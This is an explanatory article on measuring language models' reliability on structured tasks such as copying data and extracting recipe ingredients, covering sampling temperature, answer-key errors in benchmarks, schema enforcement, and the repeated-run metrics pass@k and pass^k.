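# Reliability of frontier language models on structured everyday tasks

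## What it means for a model to be reliable on an everyday task

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a written request. People use these models for writing and programming, and also for a lot of routine work with a fixed format, such as copying figures into a table, filling in a form from a letter, listing what a recipe needs, or compiling a bibliography. A model is reliable on such a task if it does the task correctly every time, even when the wording of the request changes slightly. Frontier models, the most capable available at a given date, still fall short of that standard on some easy tasks, though they succeed at very hard ones.

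FrontierMath is a set of advanced mathematics problems from the measurement organisation Epoch AI, each with a single exact number as its answer. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a review of AI in mathematical discovery, models solved about 2% of the problems when the set launched in December 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable solved about 90% by the summer of 2026. That same summer, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models on a much simpler task in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*. The models had to copy a comma-separated list of 200 to 500 measurements, in the same order, into a list in the programming language Python. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed on a substantial share of the inputs. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%.

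The researchers made the copying test harder than it sounds by choosing repetitive data, such as readings from a regular oscillation, which they suspected would cause errors. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to the error rate on an ordinary spreadsheet, and Claude Fable is not among the models they name. The results do show that a very capable model can fail at a task that a patient person would find trivial.

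Errors like these worry the people who use the models. In December 2025, Anthropic invited users of its chatbot Claude to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, lists unreliability as the most common concern, raised in 26.7% of interviews, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and human autonomy (21.9%). Unreliability here covers invented facts, inaccuracy, fake citations and the work of checking. Respondents could raise several concerns, and for many of them unreliability was not the main one. Worry about jobs was the best predictor of how a person felt about AI overall. In a separate count, 37% said that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, and about four in five of those had seen this firsthand. All the respondents were active Claude users, so the ranking may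 not hold for the wider public, and the survey does not measure how often errors occur.

### How a model produces text

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far, and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

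*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows how a model turns scores for possible next words into probabilities, using the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. It then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For "all", that is 3.32 divided by 7.49, or 0.44. If the software then draws a word at random according to these probabilities, it will draw "all" in about 44 runs out of 100 and "that" in about 8.

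Temperature is a number that divides the scores before this conversion. A temperature below 1 stretches the gaps between scores, so the likeliest word wins more often. A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps and brings the words closer to equal chances. Jurafsky and Martin give these values for the example:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
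| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Sampling divides by the temperature, which is impossible at zero, so software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to pick the most likely token every time. In principle, the same request then always produces the same text. Developers rarely run chatbots this way because the prose tends to be generic and repetitive.

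Random sampling varies a model's output, which is useful in a story but can cause errors in an ingredient list. If "nutmeg" has a probability of 0.95 at the point where it belongs, the model will write something else there in about one run in twenty. Small risks also add up over a long answer. If each of 500 entries independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, the complete list would be right only about 61% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because the model computes each token from the text before it, so an early error can change everything after it. A low temperature removes chance from the choice of token, but where the most likely token is wrong, the model will then write it on every run.

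Testers cannot always control the temperature setting. According to the documentation for LiteLLM, software that relays requests to many companies' models, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature other than the default. According to OpenRouter, which sells access to models through one interface, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer has such settings. With these models, testers have to accept the variation in outputs and measure it.

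### Why structured output suits measurement

Structured output is an answer with fixed parts that a reader can check one by one, such as a list, a table, a form or a bibliographic reference. Two careful readers will seldom disagree about whether a recipe contains butter, though they may disagree about whether an essay is good.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 5,000 questions, each with passages from Wikipedia and a template that named the fields to fill in. A program compared each field with an answer key. GPT-5.4 followed the template in 99.97% of its answers, but it filled 82.5% of the fields correctly, and only 48.6% of its answers were right in every field. The best model on individual fields, GLM-4.7, filled 83.0% of them correctly.

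Strict marking accounts for some of the missing 17%. A field scored zero if it held "United States" where the key had "American", and correct items in a different order also scored zero. One sample record has a free-text field for the model's reasoning, where two good answers would hardly ever match word for word. With partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4 scores 88.7%. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, arguing that companies usually run this kind of extraction without it. The true error rate is therefore probably lower than the headline number, though it is hard to say by how much. But the gap between form and content is too wide for marking rules alone to explain, so software that checks only the format of an answer will miss almost all the wrong values.

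### Omitted, misplaced and invented items

People tend to use "hallucination" for several different errors in a list. The software tester James Bach gave models a short text with four recipes, for pumpkin pie, French onion soup, apple pie and beef Wellington, and asked for the ingredients of the apple pie. A reply that left out the egg, which the recipe mentions only at the end, for brushing the crust, would have an omitted item. A reply that included cloves would have an item from the wrong recipe, the pumpkin pie. Vanilla extract would be an invented item, since none of the four recipes contains any.

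Each error needs its own check. Searching the source for each ingredient will catch the vanilla extract but not the cloves, because the word "cloves" does occur in the text. To catch the cloves, a checker has to look at which recipe they come from. The missing egg can be found only by comparing the reply with a complete answer key.

In Bach's runs, most of the four models added ingredients from the other recipes until the request included two extra sentences telling them to ignore everything except the apple pie. GPT-4.1 did not need these sentences. At a medium temperature, a Llama model kept to the apple pie better but left things out, listing different parts of it in different runs. All four models are now old, and current ones may well do better on so short a text, but the types of error carry over.

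The copying failures may occur largely because models lose their place in the source. Wen and colleagues suggest that a model keeps its place partly by looking for the last few characters it wrote and copying whatever came after them. Where a pattern repeats, several positions match, and the model can continue from the wrong one. Accuracy dropped steadily as they made sequences of fixed length more repetitive, which supports this explanation. They traced the mechanism in small models they had trained themselves, but it remains a conjecture for the commercial models, whose internal workings they could not inspect.

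A changed value combines two of these errors. In a meeting transcript from Singh and colleagues' test, the target market for a product was people aged 15 to 35, but one model returned "25 to 35". The answer omits the correct lower limit and replaces it with a number that has no basis in the transcript. It also looks normal, so a reader who does not check the transcript has no reason to doubt it.

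### Supplied text and memory

In all the tasks so far, the answer is in text that the user supplies. Many everyday requests include no such text, so the model has to answer from what it learned in training. If someone asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the model assigns high probabilities to "Charles" and then "Darwin" because of patterns in its training data.

When the user supplies a text, an item counts as invented if the text does not support it, even if the item is true. When the model answers from memory, an item should be judged by whether it is true of the world. Vanilla extract is therefore an error in a list drawn from Bach's recipe but acceptable in an apple pie recipe that a model writes from scratch. Other requests from memory do have a definite right answer. For example, a reference to a scientific paper either matches a real publication or is fabricated.

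A model generates tokens in the same way whether it draws on the user's text or on its training, and no step of the procedure labels which source a token came from. Knowledge from training can therefore appear in an answer that should rest on the text alone. Singh and colleagues cite a model that gave someone's occupation as "American country music artist" where the passage supported only "country music artist". Even if "American" is accurate, adding it is a mistake in this task, because whoever uses the record will assume it came from the passage.

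### Capability, reliability and consistency

A run is one attempt by a model at a task. Suppose three models each do ten runs of the apple pie list task, with the same request. Model A gives the correct list ten times. Model B gives it seven times and makes a different mistake in each of the other three runs. Model C gives the same list ten times, but that list leaves out the egg.

Capability means that a model can do the task, given enough attempts, and models A and B have both shown it. Reliability means doing the task correctly every time, even when the wording changes slightly. Model B lacks it, and model A has shown it for only one wording. Consistency means that repeated runs give the same result, right or wrong, so model C is consistent even though it has failed every time.

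Google's Gemma model behaved like Model C in the second part of Bach's test, where he took each ingredient the models had listed and asked whether it was in the apple pie recipe. Gemma wrongly answered no for egg every time, at every temperature, when the request included the two extra sentences, but answered correctly every time without them. Two testers who each used only one of these wordings would both have seen complete agreement between runs, but could have drawn opposite conclusions.

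Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured how often models behave consistently but answer wrongly. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, searching a small collection of articles step by step before replying. Mehta called a model consistent on a question if its ten runs followed no more than two different sequences of steps. Each model was consistent but mostly wrong on between 5.5% and 10% of the questions. These cases accounted for 61% of errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the steadiest model, and 25% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, the most variable. These shares are somewhat too high because the automatic marking rejected some good answers, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the key had "Pasek & Paul". The models were still right more often when they behaved consistently, on 82–87% of those questions compared with 41–65% of the questions where their runs varied most.

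Safety engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have long treated reliability as more than an average success rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take four dimensions from that practice and treat them as separate from capability:

- Consistency: the system behaves the same way each time it runs under the same conditions.
- Robustness: performance holds up, or declines gradually, when conditions change, for instance when a user rephrases the request.
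- Predictability: the system's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Bounded severity: when the system does fail, the damage stays within acceptable limits.

Gemma's answers about the egg were consistent but not robust. The severity of the error depends on who needs the list. A home baker would get a paler crust, but someone checking the pie for allergens could end up in hospital.

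## Writing the test: a recipe's ingredient list as the example

A cook can judge a chatbot's ingredient list for apple pie at a glance, but measuring how often such lists are right requires a fixed source text, exact wording for the request, an answer format that a program can read, a rule for what counts as correct, and repeated runs. James Bach's experiment with four recipes shows how to combine most of these. Its scores do not use an answer key, a list of the answers accepted as correct, so the test is easy to set up but misses some errors.

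### How the apple pie test works

Bach (2025) describes the general procedure in *Seriously Testing LLMs*. The tester asks a model to list every item of a certain kind in a text, such as people's names or medical conditions, and repeats the request at least 10 times, perhaps 25. For each item that appeared in any list, the tester then asks the model the same number of times whether the item is in the text. A dependable model would return identical lists and then answer yes for every item. The procedure compares a model's answers only with one another, so it works on texts without an answer key.

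For the list request in the apple pie version, Bach asked for every unique ingredient in the recipe, names only, in JSON, a text format that programs can read. For the follow-up question, he asked whether a particular item was an ingredient in that recipe and required an answer of true or false. He used a basic wording and a longer one that began with the two extra sentences about ignoring the other recipes. He considered those sentences redundant because the basic wording already named the apple pie.

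Bach tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, a Llama model and a Gemma model at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, using 6,310 prompts. Nearly all of them must have been true-or-false questions. Four models, three temperatures and two wordings make 24 combinations. If each had ten runs, as Bach's account of Gemma implies, requesting the ingredient lists took only 240 prompts. The other 6,070 would be ten questions about each of 607 items, or about 25 items per combination, for a pie with roughly 13 ingredients. Some of the extra items are different names for the same ingredient, which Bach counted separately, and the rest do not belong in the pie. The test therefore takes more prompts the worse a model does, because each extra item adds ten questions.

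### Miss rate, repudiation and ambivalence

Bach calculated three scores for each combination of model, temperature and wording. One of them, the miss rate, measures how far the ten lists fall short of being identical. Suppose the lists contain 15 distinct items between them. Identical lists would mention each item ten times, or 150 mentions in total. If the lists contain only 135 mentions, 15 are missing, and the miss rate is 15 divided by 150, or 10%. In the worst case, no two lists share an item. For example, if each list named a single, different ingredient, there would be 10 mentions out of a possible 100, a miss rate of 90%.

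Repudiation is the number of times the model answers "false" about an item it listed, divided by the same number of possible mentions. A model that listed 15 items and then denied three of them in all ten runs would score 30 out of 150, or 20%.

Ambivalence is the share of distinct items that the model left out of at least one list or denied at least once. It shows whether the omissions and denials are concentrated in a few items or spread across many. The 15 missing mentions in the example could come from three items that are each missing from five lists, which gives an ambivalence of 3 out of 15, or 20%. They could also come from all 15 items each missing from one list, which gives 100%.

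The name "miss rate" is misleading, because the score compares the lists with one another and not with the recipe. If a model lists all 13 ingredients correctly in each of ten runs but adds five items from the beef Wellington in one of them, there are 18 distinct items, 180 possible mentions and 135 actual ones. The miss rate is then 25%, although the model never left out an ingredient. If it added the same five items in every run, the miss rate would be zero even though every list would be wrong.

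Repudiation has a similar weakness. If a model lists cloves and later correctly says that they are not in the pie, the correction counts against it. The true-or-false questions also cover only ingredients that appear in a list, so a model that leaves out the egg every time can get a perfect score on all three measures.

Bach says he was measuring consistency, not correctness. To test correctness as well, he suggests that testers who have the resources add some items known to be in the text and some known to be absent.

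### What the four models did

With the basic wording, most of the models listed stray ingredients that varied from run to run, which raised their miss rates. The two extra sentences cut the miss rates of GPT-3.5 and Gemma sharply, because both then listed only the apple pie's ingredients. At a temperature of 0.4, Llama's miss rate stayed near 25% because its selection of pie ingredients still changed between runs. At 0.8, it continued to list items from the other recipes despite the extra sentences.

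GPT-4.1, the best model, did not need the extra sentences that two other models had needed. It was nearly perfect and confirmed every item it had listed. Its one lapse came at temperature 0, where the longer wording made its lists slightly less consistent.

Answers to the true-or-false questions were stranger. Llama answered "false" for every item, at every temperature and with both wordings. GPT-3.5 did the same with the basic wording but confirmed many items with the longer one, in no obvious pattern. Gemma denied only the egg with the longer wording. With the basic wording, granulated sugar was the only real ingredient that caused problems, and Bach could not explain the change from egg to sugar.

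Llama's blanket denial is poor evidence that it cannot find an ingredient, since it had just listed several. It may have been reacting to the form of the question. Bach's suggested control items would help, because a model that always answers "false" would get every absent item right and every present item wrong, a pattern a tester would notice at once.

The models are old. Bach does not give version numbers for Llama or Gemma, so nobody can repeat his runs exactly. He also used only one short text, which he regarded as an easy case. The method is still useful, as is the finding that a harmless-looking change of wording can matter more than a change of temperature.

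### Newer tests of lists and forms

Published tests on food and allergens tend to cover older models. *Using a Large Language Model Chatbot for Allergen Avoidance Counseling* reports that GPT-4 recommended some unsuitable products for people with skin allergies. The researchers used the ordinary ChatGPT website, where they could not record the exact version or settings.

In *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning*, three reviewers checked meal plans that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama wrote for kidney patients. They recorded no invented content, so a test for invented items alone would have given all four chatbots full marks. The most common fault was an incomplete description of a composite dish, such as a Spanish flan with no ingredients listed. This affected 70% of Claude's answers, 52% of ChatGPT's, 22% of Llama's and 20% of Gemini's. Errors of all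 kinds were about twice as frequent when the patient wanted a particular cuisine.

*RxEval* (2026) includes a medical counterpart to Bach's extra sentences. The test asks models to choose a patient's medications from several options. In 137 cases, Gemini 3 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a drug that the patient's record listed as an allergy. When the researchers repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, the model no longer chose a listed drug in 117 of those cases (85%). The repeated list contained nothing new, so the models had probably overlooked the allergies earlier in the long prompt. Some of the errors might have disappeared anyway if the researchers had rerun the prompt unchanged. The 137 cases are all failures, so they don't give an overall error rate.

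The benchmark by Singh and colleagues, in which models fill in templates from supplied text, allows a rough comparison across model generations. GPT-4.1, the best model in Bach's test, correctly filled 81.1% of the fields from Wikipedia passages, and the much newer GPT-5.4 filled 82.5%. GPT-5.4 may do better in normal use, with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The small gain is still a reason to test a new model on simple extraction instead of assuming it has improved there as much as in mathematics.

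### Deciding what counts as correct

To check whether a list is right, and not just repeatable, the tester needs an answer key, which takes some thought even for one apple pie. Bach's basic reading gives 13 ingredients: flour, salt, unsalted butter, ice water, apples, granulated sugar, brown sugar, cinnamon, nutmeg, lemon juice, butter, an egg and coarse sugar. But the butter dotted on the filling could be the same unsalted butter that goes into the crust, which leaves 12. The recipe also suggests Granny Smith or Honeycrisp apples, and a reader who lists the two separately gets 14. Someone who merges the butters and splits the apples also gets 13, but the items differ from Bach's, so counting them is not enough to check the list.

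A tester can narrow the request, for instance by telling the model to treat all butter as one ingredient. That makes marking easier but makes the request less like what a cook would type. Or the tester can widen the answer key to accept every reasonable version, which means thinking of them all in advance.

Some items with more than one defensible answer will still get into the test. Pelgrom and Grahn (2025), in *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, had two models read 3,000 Swedish receipts and compared their answers for five fields with a key. They checked the mismatches by hand and set aside 488, somewhat under a tenth of them, because the model's answer was as defensible as the key's. On one receipt, the total was 180 but the card payment was 179.90, and the key had one figure while the model gave the other.

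A tester can also write the key first. For *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) had GPT-4o invent completed forms, such as sick-leave requests and conference registrations, and then write an e-mail containing the details of each form. The models under test had to recover the form from the e-mail, and the original form served as the key. The researchers checked the pairs by hand and removed or corrected faulty ones. The drawback is that these e-mails are tidier than real ones, because every message contains everything the form needs.

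### When the key is wrong

Errors in an answer key can badly distort results, as happened with τ-bench, a widely used test of AI agents in customer service. Agents are models that can operate software as well as write text. A simulated customer makes a request, such as changing a booking, and the test compares the agent's actions with a reference solution. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked the 50 airline tasks against the airline's written policy and found errors in 24 of them.

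Some reference solutions broke the airline's rules. One required the agent to send a $150 voucher for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only when the customer changes or cancels the booking. Another charged for two bags that should have been free. Other reference solutions were too narrow, accepting only one order of steps when several were allowed. In addition, 31 of the 50 customer instructions left out necessary details. For example, a customer with two credit cards on file might ask to pay with "the credit card" when the test accepted only one of them.

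Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys, filled in the missing details and ran three models on both versions:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first. With 50 tasks and three runs, the differences in the first column could be chance, but GPT-5's gain of more than 30 points is too large for that. Anyone who chose a model using the original scores could have picked the wrong one. Because the corrected version also has fuller instructions, the table does not show how much of the change came from the keys alone.

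Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 faulty tasks from their study of reliability and compared results with and without them. Accuracy was higher on the remaining 26 tasks, and the models' stated confidence matched their success more closely. A wrong answer key can make a model look overconfident by marking a confident, correct answer as a failure. Consistency did not improve uniformly, which makes sense because a wrong key can reject the same correct answer on every run. *Princeton's Benchmark* page for the cleaned set also mentions wrong passenger details and tasks that are impossible to complete because they refer to dates already past.

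An answer key can also be too lenient. *Veritas* (2026) found 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which the reference solution changes nothing in the database. On these tasks, the marking program cannot distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing. In Terminal-Bench, another benchmark, the reference solution failed its own tests on 22 of 66 tasks when the researchers ran it on their systems.

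Before giving the test to any model, testers can catch both problems by scoring a few answers they wrote themselves. For the apple pie, the answer key should score 100%, an empty list should score zero, and a list with cloves in place of cinnamon should lose marks.

Other faults show up only when models fail. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read the transcript of each failed τ-bench airline run, along with the policy and the answer key, and judge whether the agent or the test was at fault. Checks like this are much quicker than reviewing every task by hand, but they cover only failed runs, so they cannot find a key that accepts wrong answers.

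### Cleaning up simple benchmarks

Once models reach about 95% on a benchmark, researchers tend to attribute the remaining errors to faulty questions and move on to something harder. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) investigated these errors in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, using samples from 15 such benchmarks, including school arithmetic, table reading and reading comprehension. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, such as one in which ten cattle stalls later became twenty.

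Faults in the tests caused many of the apparent errors. On SVAMP, which contains simple arithmetic problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 after the clean-up. On GSM8K, which contains primary-school word problems, it fell from 10.1 to 5.2. But on the Winograd questions, which ask what a pronoun refers to, it fell only from 16.6 to 15.0, so nearly all of those errors were real mistakes by the models. Even the best model, OpenAI's o1, made mistakes on five of the 15 sets.

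Removing the faulty questions revealed patterns in the real failures, including one that nobody would have found among the mislabelled questions. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 pupils by 6 seats per bus to get 737 buses, then wrongly rounded up to 738 because there cannot be a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. The models tested date from January 2025 or earlier, so these particular mistakes may be gone.

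The clean-up misses a bad question if every model's answer happens to match the key. Human checkers make mistakes too. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their mathematics answers with those from an earlier expert review and found one difference, where an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

The reading comprehension sets had problems in up to 30% of questions, mostly because there were too many acceptable answers to list. Singh and colleagues took the text questions for their benchmark from one of these sets, HotpotQA. They wrote new answer keys and, after checking samples, estimated that about 3% of the records still contained errors. Some ambiguous questions may also remain.

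### Scoring items and scoring whole lists

Once there is a sound key, a list can be scored on precision and recall. Precision is the share of listed items that are correct, and recall is the share of items in the key that appear in the list. Suppose a model leaves out the egg, lists the other 12 ingredients and adds cloves, ginger and vanilla extract. Of its 15 items, 12 are correct, so its precision is 80%. It lists 12 of the 13 ingredients in the key, so its recall is 92%.

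Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single number called F1, which is twice the number of correct items divided by the combined length of the list and the key. Here that is 24 divided by 28, or 86%. F1 is convenient for ranking models, but it treats a missing egg and an added clove as equally bad. Recall is what matters to someone with an egg allergy, while low precision on a shopping list means buying unneeded items.

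The marking program should also ignore order when order does not matter. Singh and colleagues' program compares items by position, which suits the lines of a receipt. If it marked the apple pie list and a model had left out the flour at the top, every later ingredient would be one place too high, and the model could score zero for a list with 12 correct ingredients.

Scores for single items make a model look better than scores for whole lists. If a model handles each of 13 ingredients correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole list right 77% of the time (0.98^13), so nearly one list in four has a mistake. To get 99% of lists completely right, the model would need about 99.92% accuracy on each ingredient. Real errors often cluster, so more lists may be fully correct than this calculation suggests, but the average item score does not show how many. A separate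 measure, pass^k, covers whether the model gets the whole list right on every one of several runs, which is harder still.

In the form-filling test by Tenckhoff and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 0.96 out of 1 on individual fields, but only 52% of its forms were entirely correct. Depending on the type, forms average between five and nine values. If 0.96 were the chance of getting each value exactly right, about three quarters of the forms would have been perfect. The actual share is lower partly because the field score gives partial credit for near misses, such as a slightly different phrase, while a form with even one near miss counts as wrong. GPT-4o is an old model, and the other 22 models tested were small or mid-sized open ones, so the figures do not describe the current frontier.

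Which score to report depends on how the lists will be used. If a person will check each list, item scores give a fair idea of how much correcting is needed. If a program will use the lists without anyone checking them first, the share of perfect lists is the relevant number.

### Why valid JSON can still be wrong

Bach asked for JSON in his prompts and relied on the models to comply. Many companies now offer a stricter option, in which the user supplies a template, called a schema, and the software enforces it. The software chooses each token only from those that fit the template. If the template calls for true or false, the model can output only one of those two values. But for an ingredient list the template can only require pieces of text, so it allows both "cloves" and "cinnamon", regardless of which the recipe lists.

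Tenckhoff and colleagues measured the effect by running their models with the template and an example in the prompt, and then running them again with the template enforced as well. These are the totals for all models:

| Outcome | Template in prompt only | Template also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable answers | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
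| Completely correct forms | 7,791 | 7,646 |

Enforcement almost eliminated unusable answers, but the number of completely correct forms fell slightly. The number of wrong values rose, partly because an unusable answer has no fields to mark, but once enforcement makes it readable, it can contribute several wrong values. This doesn't explain the whole rise, because some models also made errors on forms they had filled in correctly without enforcement. GPT-4o made at least one error on 473 of 995 forms without enforcement and on 555 with it. Correct answers may go wrong because, when the software blocks the token a model would have chosen, the model has to continue from a less likely one.

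Singh and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on 115 meeting transcripts, with newer models. Transcripts are much harder than Wikipedia passages, and the best model filled in only 23.7% of the values correctly under the normal settings. This test gives zero for every value in an answer that breaks the template, so a model's score can rise simply because more of its answers are valid. Dividing the share of correct values by the share of valid answers gives a rough figure for accuracy within the valid ones:

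| Model | Valid answers, without → with enforcement | Correct values, all answers | Correct values, valid answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

The last column hardly changes. The two Gemini models scored higher with enforcement because more of their answers were valid, while the values were about as accurate as before. GPT-5.4 produced fewer valid answers with enforcement than without, which should be impossible if enforcement works as described. One possible reason is the 2,048-token limit on each answer, since JSON that is cut off is invalid even if enforcement worked on every token.

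## Running the same task many times and measuring consistency

To find out how often a model gets a task right, a tester has to repeat the same request and count the successes, since a single run shows only one outcome. The counts for each task also show whether failures recur on the same few tasks or occur unpredictably on all of them, which an average across tasks doesn't show.

Many benchmarks still don't repeat tasks. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a test of computer science research and development published in October, ran each of its 12 agents once per task. This is enough to compare averages, but users can't tell whether an agent that succeeded on a task would succeed on it again.

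### How to repeat a test

The tester first fixes the model version, the wording of the request, the source text and any available settings. Each run starts in a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may copy it. The tester sets the number of runs in advance, since stopping after a lucky streak would inflate the score. A program then marks every answer against the same key, and the tester records the number of runs, *n*, and the number of successes, *c*, for each task.

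Some runs fail for reasons other than a wrong answer. Rabanser and colleagues retried up to three times when the connection to a model failed, so that a brief outage would not count against the model. *FrontierCS 2* counted two runs by Gemini 4 Argon as failures after the provider refused to complete them. Either policy can be right, but the tester should choose one before seeing the results.

Keeping the raw answers also helps, because a tester who finds a mistake in the answer key can mark everything again without paying for new runs. Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, saved each model's answers before marking them and recorded the model's identifier and the date of access. The date matters because companies sometimes update a model without changing its name.

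### The formulas for pass@k and pass^k

Testers use two measures to summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. It suits tasks where a user can recognise a correct answer and discard the rest, such as writing a program that can be checked with tests. Pass^k is the probability that all *k* runs succeed, which matters more when nobody checks the answers. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on code generation by Chen and colleagues, and pass^k to a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues that introduced τ-bench, the customer service test.

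For a task with *c* successes in *n* runs, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. The formula for pass^k therefore gives the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. The formula for pass@k gives 1 minus the share that contain only failures. To score a whole benchmark, the tester calculates the figure for each task and takes the average, as *WRIT* (2026) describes for pass^k.

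Suppose a model gets the apple pie list right in seven of ten runs. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs. In 35 of them all three runs are successes, and in one of them all three are failures. So pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%, and pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. In three tries, the model almost always gets the list right at least once, but it usually also gets it wrong at least once.

Raising the observed success rate to the power of *k* tends to overestimate the chance that all *k* runs succeed. If a model's true rate is 0.7, some tests will measure 0.6 and others 0.8. The cubes of those two numbers average 0.364, whereas the cube of 0.7 is 0.343. Counting groups of runs avoids this bias, but works only if *k* is no larger than *n*.

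Both formulas describe runs that have already happened. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking tasks, states that pass^k can be read as a forecast only if the runs are independent and the model and its set-up stay the same. An update to the model can make the old figure useless as a forecast.

### Two models with the same average

Two hypothetical models, Model D and Model E, each average 80% over ten tasks. Model D has an 80% chance of solving each task, while Model E always solves the same eight and never solves the other two.

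| Measure | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1.00 |

These are the two extremes, so any model that averages 80% will have a pass^5 between 33% and 80%. The closer it is to 80%, the more its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. A company could run Model E unattended once it knew which two tasks to give to a person. Model D may fail on any task, but it will do better than Model E for someone who can check the answers and try again.

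Real models tend to fall in between. According to *GRADUS* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 averages 90% on τ²-bench, with a pass^3 of 82%. If all the tasks were equally hard for it, pass^3 would be about 73%. GPT-5.2 averages 86% and has a pass^3 of 76%, compared with about 64% if the tasks were equally hard. Both models evidently fail some tasks repeatedly and many others almost never.

The last row of the table shows outcome consistency, a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. For each task, the tester takes the share of successful runs, *p*, and calculates (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Outcome consistency is the average of these values over all tasks. Model D scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, on every task, and Model E scores 1 on every task, including the two it never solves.

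This measure depends only on whether each attempt succeeds or fails. A model that fails every task gets a perfect score, even if it gives a different wrong answer each time, so the score means little without the success rate.

The outcome consistency score also comes out too high when there are few runs. A task that a model solves exactly half the time should score 0, but five runs cannot split evenly. The closest split, three to two, scores 0.04. A split of four to one scores 0.36, and five identical results score 1. These splits have probabilities of 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25%, so the average score is 0.2. In general, such a task scores 1/*n* on average over *n* runs. Model D would score about 0.49 instead of 0.36 with five runs. Outcome consistency scores are comparable only if they use the same number of runs.

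### How many runs are enough

A perfect record over a few runs is weak evidence of reliability. A model that fails 5% of the time has a 4.6% chance of completing 60 runs without a failure (0.95^60). At the usual 95% confidence level, 60 flawless runs therefore rule out failure rates of 5% or more, but not rates much lower than that.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
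|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For 20 runs or more, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answers.

Bach's suggestion of 10 to 25 runs is reasonable for finding common problems. Ten runs have a 97% chance of exposing a mistake that a model makes 30% of the time. But they will miss a mistake it makes 5% of the time about six times in ten, which is serious if the mistake is leaving out an allergen.

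When some runs fail, the tester can report a range instead of a single rate. Zhou and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard formula that works reasonably well even for small samples. For seven successes in ten runs, it gives a 95% range of 40% to 89%, which narrows to 60% to 78% for 70 successes in 100 runs.

Repeating one task doesn't show how a model performs on other tasks. With 100 runs, a tester could ask for one recipe 100 times, ten recipes ten times each, or 100 recipes once each. The first option measures performance on a single recipe precisely. The last gives the best estimate of average performance across recipes but doesn't measure consistency. Asking for ten recipes ten times each is a sensible compromise, though ten recipes are too few to represent all the recipes people use.

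A benchmark's margin of error has to reflect that runs of the same task are related. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. The researchers calculated the uncertainty in the average by repeatedly drawing random samples of tasks, keeping all 20 runs of each task together. Treating the 10,140 runs as unrelated would have made the results look more certain than they were.

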